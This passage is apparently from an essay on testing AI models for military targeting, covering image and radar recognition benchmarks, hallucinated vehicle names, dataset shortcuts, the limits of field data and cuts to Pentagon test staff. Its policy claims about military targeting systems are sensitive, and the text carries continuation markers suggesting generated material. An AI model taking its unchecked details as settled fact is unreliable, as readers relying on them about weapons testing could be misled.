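The zero, though, seems more likely to come from a mismatch between the coordinates the models wrote and those the scoring program expected than from poor performance. Several of the strong Qwen models also scored 0.00%, and a capable model that was merely bad at the task would get a few boxes right by luck. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage, because Lai and colleagues used it to write the descriptions of the objects, which people then checked.

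GPT-5.4 scored 41.2% at naming the exact type of site, while GPT-4o, a much older model from the same company, scored 77.2%. The newer model may have been worse at this, or it may have phrased its answers in a way that the scoring program rejected. Either would matter in a system that expects answers in a fixed form. This result is relevant to the 30-day rule because a force that replaces one model with its successor can't assume that the new one is better at every task.

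Radar is a harder case because general models have been trained on far fewer radar images than photographs. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) further trained LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 3,112 MSTAR chips. The chips showed the usual ten vehicles and a simple geometric test object. They adjusted only 0.06% of the model's parameters, using a single graphics card and just two passes through the chips.

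The best saved version scored 98.2% on the standard change from 17° to 15°, close to the 99% that specialised networks score. The average over five saved versions, 95.8%, is the safer figure because the researchers identified the best version by its score on the test chips.

Three other findings matter more to a tester. The first is that the last saved version sometimes named vehicles that don't exist, such as "D-72" and "DMP-28", apparently by mixing pieces of real names. A conventional classifier can't do this because it chooses from a fixed list, but LLaVA-NeXT writes a name piece by piece, and "ZSU-23-4" takes seven pieces. Developers can prevent invented names by restricting the model to a fixed list too, but they have to add that restriction themselves.

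The model also confused the BMP-2 with the BTR-70 more than any other pair. The chips for both vehicles came from a 1995 collection at Redstone Arsenal, and they were the only ones that the researchers had converted to JPEG themselves. Eight of the other nine types came from Eglin Air Force Base a year later. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise the compression or some other trait of the collection. That would explain the errors, since a model that recognised only the file type could narrow a chip down to these two vehicles but not tell them apart. So a general model can pick up the same kind of shortcut as a small network.

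Finally, training for one task seems to have made the model lose its generality. In a second experiment, the researchers trained it to write a short caption for each vehicle, such as "a wheeled amphibious armored scout car". When they asked whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked, it nearly always output one of the captions. The model had in effect become a narrow system, and testers could have treated it as one.

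The evidence on newer radar models is thin. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published results of 115 models relevant to radar, 40 of which handle language. Language models built specially for radar did not clearly outperform those trained on a mixture of satellite images. According to the review, researchers have "insufficiently evaluated" radar language models on abilities including fine-grained target recognition, counting and precise location.

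*Preserving the Manifold* (2026) covers the ability that would help most in a war, recognising a class in radar images from its name alone, without training images of it. It identifies only two published vision-language models that could do this under the same test conditions.

### The case for fielding general models quickly

One argument for using general models is speed. The ATRNet-STAR dataset took about ten months to collect and label, while the campaign against Iran reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If an enemy brings out a new launcher on the first day of such a war, an analyst could describe it to a general model that afternoon, but a recogniser that depends on a conventional collection will not be ready until long after the war ends.

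A fair test also compares the software with what troops would do without it, not with a perfect recogniser. A tired analyst watching eight video feeds misses things too. Joseph Welch, who leads NGC2 for the Army, told reporters that even false detections help, because soldiers can reject them quickly and no longer have to search everywhere. On this view, a mediocre model today may save more lives than an excellent one next year, and the force can improve it in the meantime.

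A test range also cannot reproduce a war, because real enemies choose their own camouflage and real operators are frightened and short of sleep. Supporters of fast deployment can therefore argue that field use is the most realistic test available. Commercial software companies release a basic product early and improve it from users' reports, and Congress's audit office, the GAO, has urged the Pentagon to work more like this.

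I find the first two points strong for software that helps a person search, and weaker for software that proposes what to strike.

 A wrong suggestion costs a searcher a few seconds, whereas a wrong target can cost lives.

### What field use can and can't measure

The claim that war is itself a test depends on somebody recording which targets were actually present. If a system reports 100 tanks in a week and troops later confirm 80 of them, its precision is 80%, but its detection probability is unknown because nobody has a list of the tanks it missed. The troops' records would be the same whether the sector held 100 tanks, of which the system found 80%, or 400, of which it found 20%.

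Even the confirmed figure can be misleading, because a strike may destroy the evidence of what the target was, and analysts who trust the software too much will confirm its mistakes. Welch said that soldiers' reactions to the software's recommendations could be used to train the models further. This would work well only if soldiers judged the recommendations carefully, because hurried soldiers would approve mistakes and so train the models to repeat them.

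Field data become useful when a force independently checks a random sample of images, including those in which the software reported nothing. A team that labelled 500 such images a week would find some of the missed tanks and could track accuracy over time. But this is a test that the force has to design and fund, and it doesn't happen just because the software is in use.

### The case for testing the narrow parts

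The opposing argument starts from the lack of a settled method. The Pentagon's manual for operational testing of AI leaves out generative models. Kane and Chaudhry argue that such models do many tasks and change constantly, so a single test before fielding is no longer enough. They support faster adoption and call the removal of old barriers overdue, but they object that rushing evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and then stop using it.

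They cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models date from early 2025 or before and had to answer from memory. A model in Maven can work from documents the software supplies, so its error rate could be very different. The range does support their narrower point that reliability varies greatly by task and model.

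A practical response is to divide the system into functions and test each one that has known correct answers. In a hypothetical targeting system, one program finds vehicles in an image, a second names them, a third looks up the location in a database, and a language model writes a ranked list for the commander. Testers can score the first two with the methods used for any recogniser. They can also check part of the language model's work, for instance by giving it 500 records and counting how often it copies the coordinates correctly.

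If the system makes no mistakes in 500 independent records, the rule of three supports an error rate below 0.6%. At 1,000 targets a day, that rate would still mean six wrong locations a day. The test is worth doing because it takes few resources and the result could change a commander's mind, although it doesn't measure the quality of the ranking.

Testing the parts has two weaknesses, so the whole chain needs testing as well. First, testers have to know what the parts are. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns of "hidden AI" that users and testers may not know about, and recommends contracts that oblige suppliers to disclose which elements use AI. Second, it notes that measures of a single module may not match how the system performs in operations. For example, the database program might correctly return a record marked as ten years old, but the language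 model might leave the age out of its summary. Both could pass their own tests, and the commander would still take an old record for a current one. The Minab strike makes that risk hard to dismiss.

The 30-day rule doesn't have to exclude any of this. Building a set of labelled images takes months, but a test team can do it before the model exists, and running a new model on the stored set then takes hours. A force with good hidden test sets for its twenty most important functions could screen each new release in a few days and spend the rest of the month on the failures. Without those sets, 30 days is far too short. Much of the dispute about speed is therefore about whether anyone has the staff and money to build them in advance.

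### Who is left to do the testing?

The staffing trend is discouraging. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E, the operational test office, to cut its civilian staff and drop any functions the law doesn't require, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). A second memorandum, in November, directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline its requirements so that weapons reach troops sooner.

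The GAO also found weaknesses in the old system. It compared the department's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital models and keep asking users for feedback. The policies for urgent purchases and software included some of these practices, but the policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Testing in repeated cycles suits AI models well, but it needs testers throughout a project, which is difficult to arrange while tester numbers are being cut.

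DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, covers the year to 30 September 2025. The office had 173 systems under oversight. It judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, which is similar to earlier years. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess, four (36%) were effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With 11 systems, a result that low would occur about one time in five even if nothing had changed, so it isn't good evidence of a decline.

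More worryingly, DOT&E lacked the data to fully judge effectiveness, suitability or survivability in ten of its 28 system reports. These reports came from early fielding and early tests, and a policy of earlier fielding will probably produce more of them. DOT&E also plans to study the effect of "recent T&E workforce reductions" and lists software integration and data analysis among the skills needed to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems.

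The annual report has no chapter on Maven or NGC2, but its reporting year ended before the Fort Carson recogniser trial and the war with Iran, so the omission is weak evidence of how well anyone tested them. The next edition will be more informative. The department is making Maven a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the department's plans and budget and should make independent testing easier to demand.

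The office that runs Maven, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the order didn't change existing AI regulations and that the office promised to continue its programmes without interruption.

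The loss of information that came with the new name matters more than the name itself. The office's website now lists only its head and his deputy, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that the officer appointed to the job in August had already left it and that several other senior posts were empty. If a tester finds that Maven ranks targets badly, someone must have the authority to restrict it, and outsiders can't currently tell who that is.

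### Britain and NATO

British policy puts more weight on naming the responsible person. The Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers AI from planning through to use. It provides for Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee how their part of the ministry applies the rules. This gives testers someone to report bad results to, though it doesn't guarantee good tests.

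NATO's approach is closer to narrow-first testing. In its 2021 AI strategy, allies agreed that each AI application should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout its life. A system that recognises ten types of vehicle fits this easily, because testers can check its answers against the known identity of the vehicle in each image. NATO's own version of Maven, bought in 2025, is harder to fit. Helping a headquarters to plan could also count as a defined use on paper, but it has no set of correct answers to test against.
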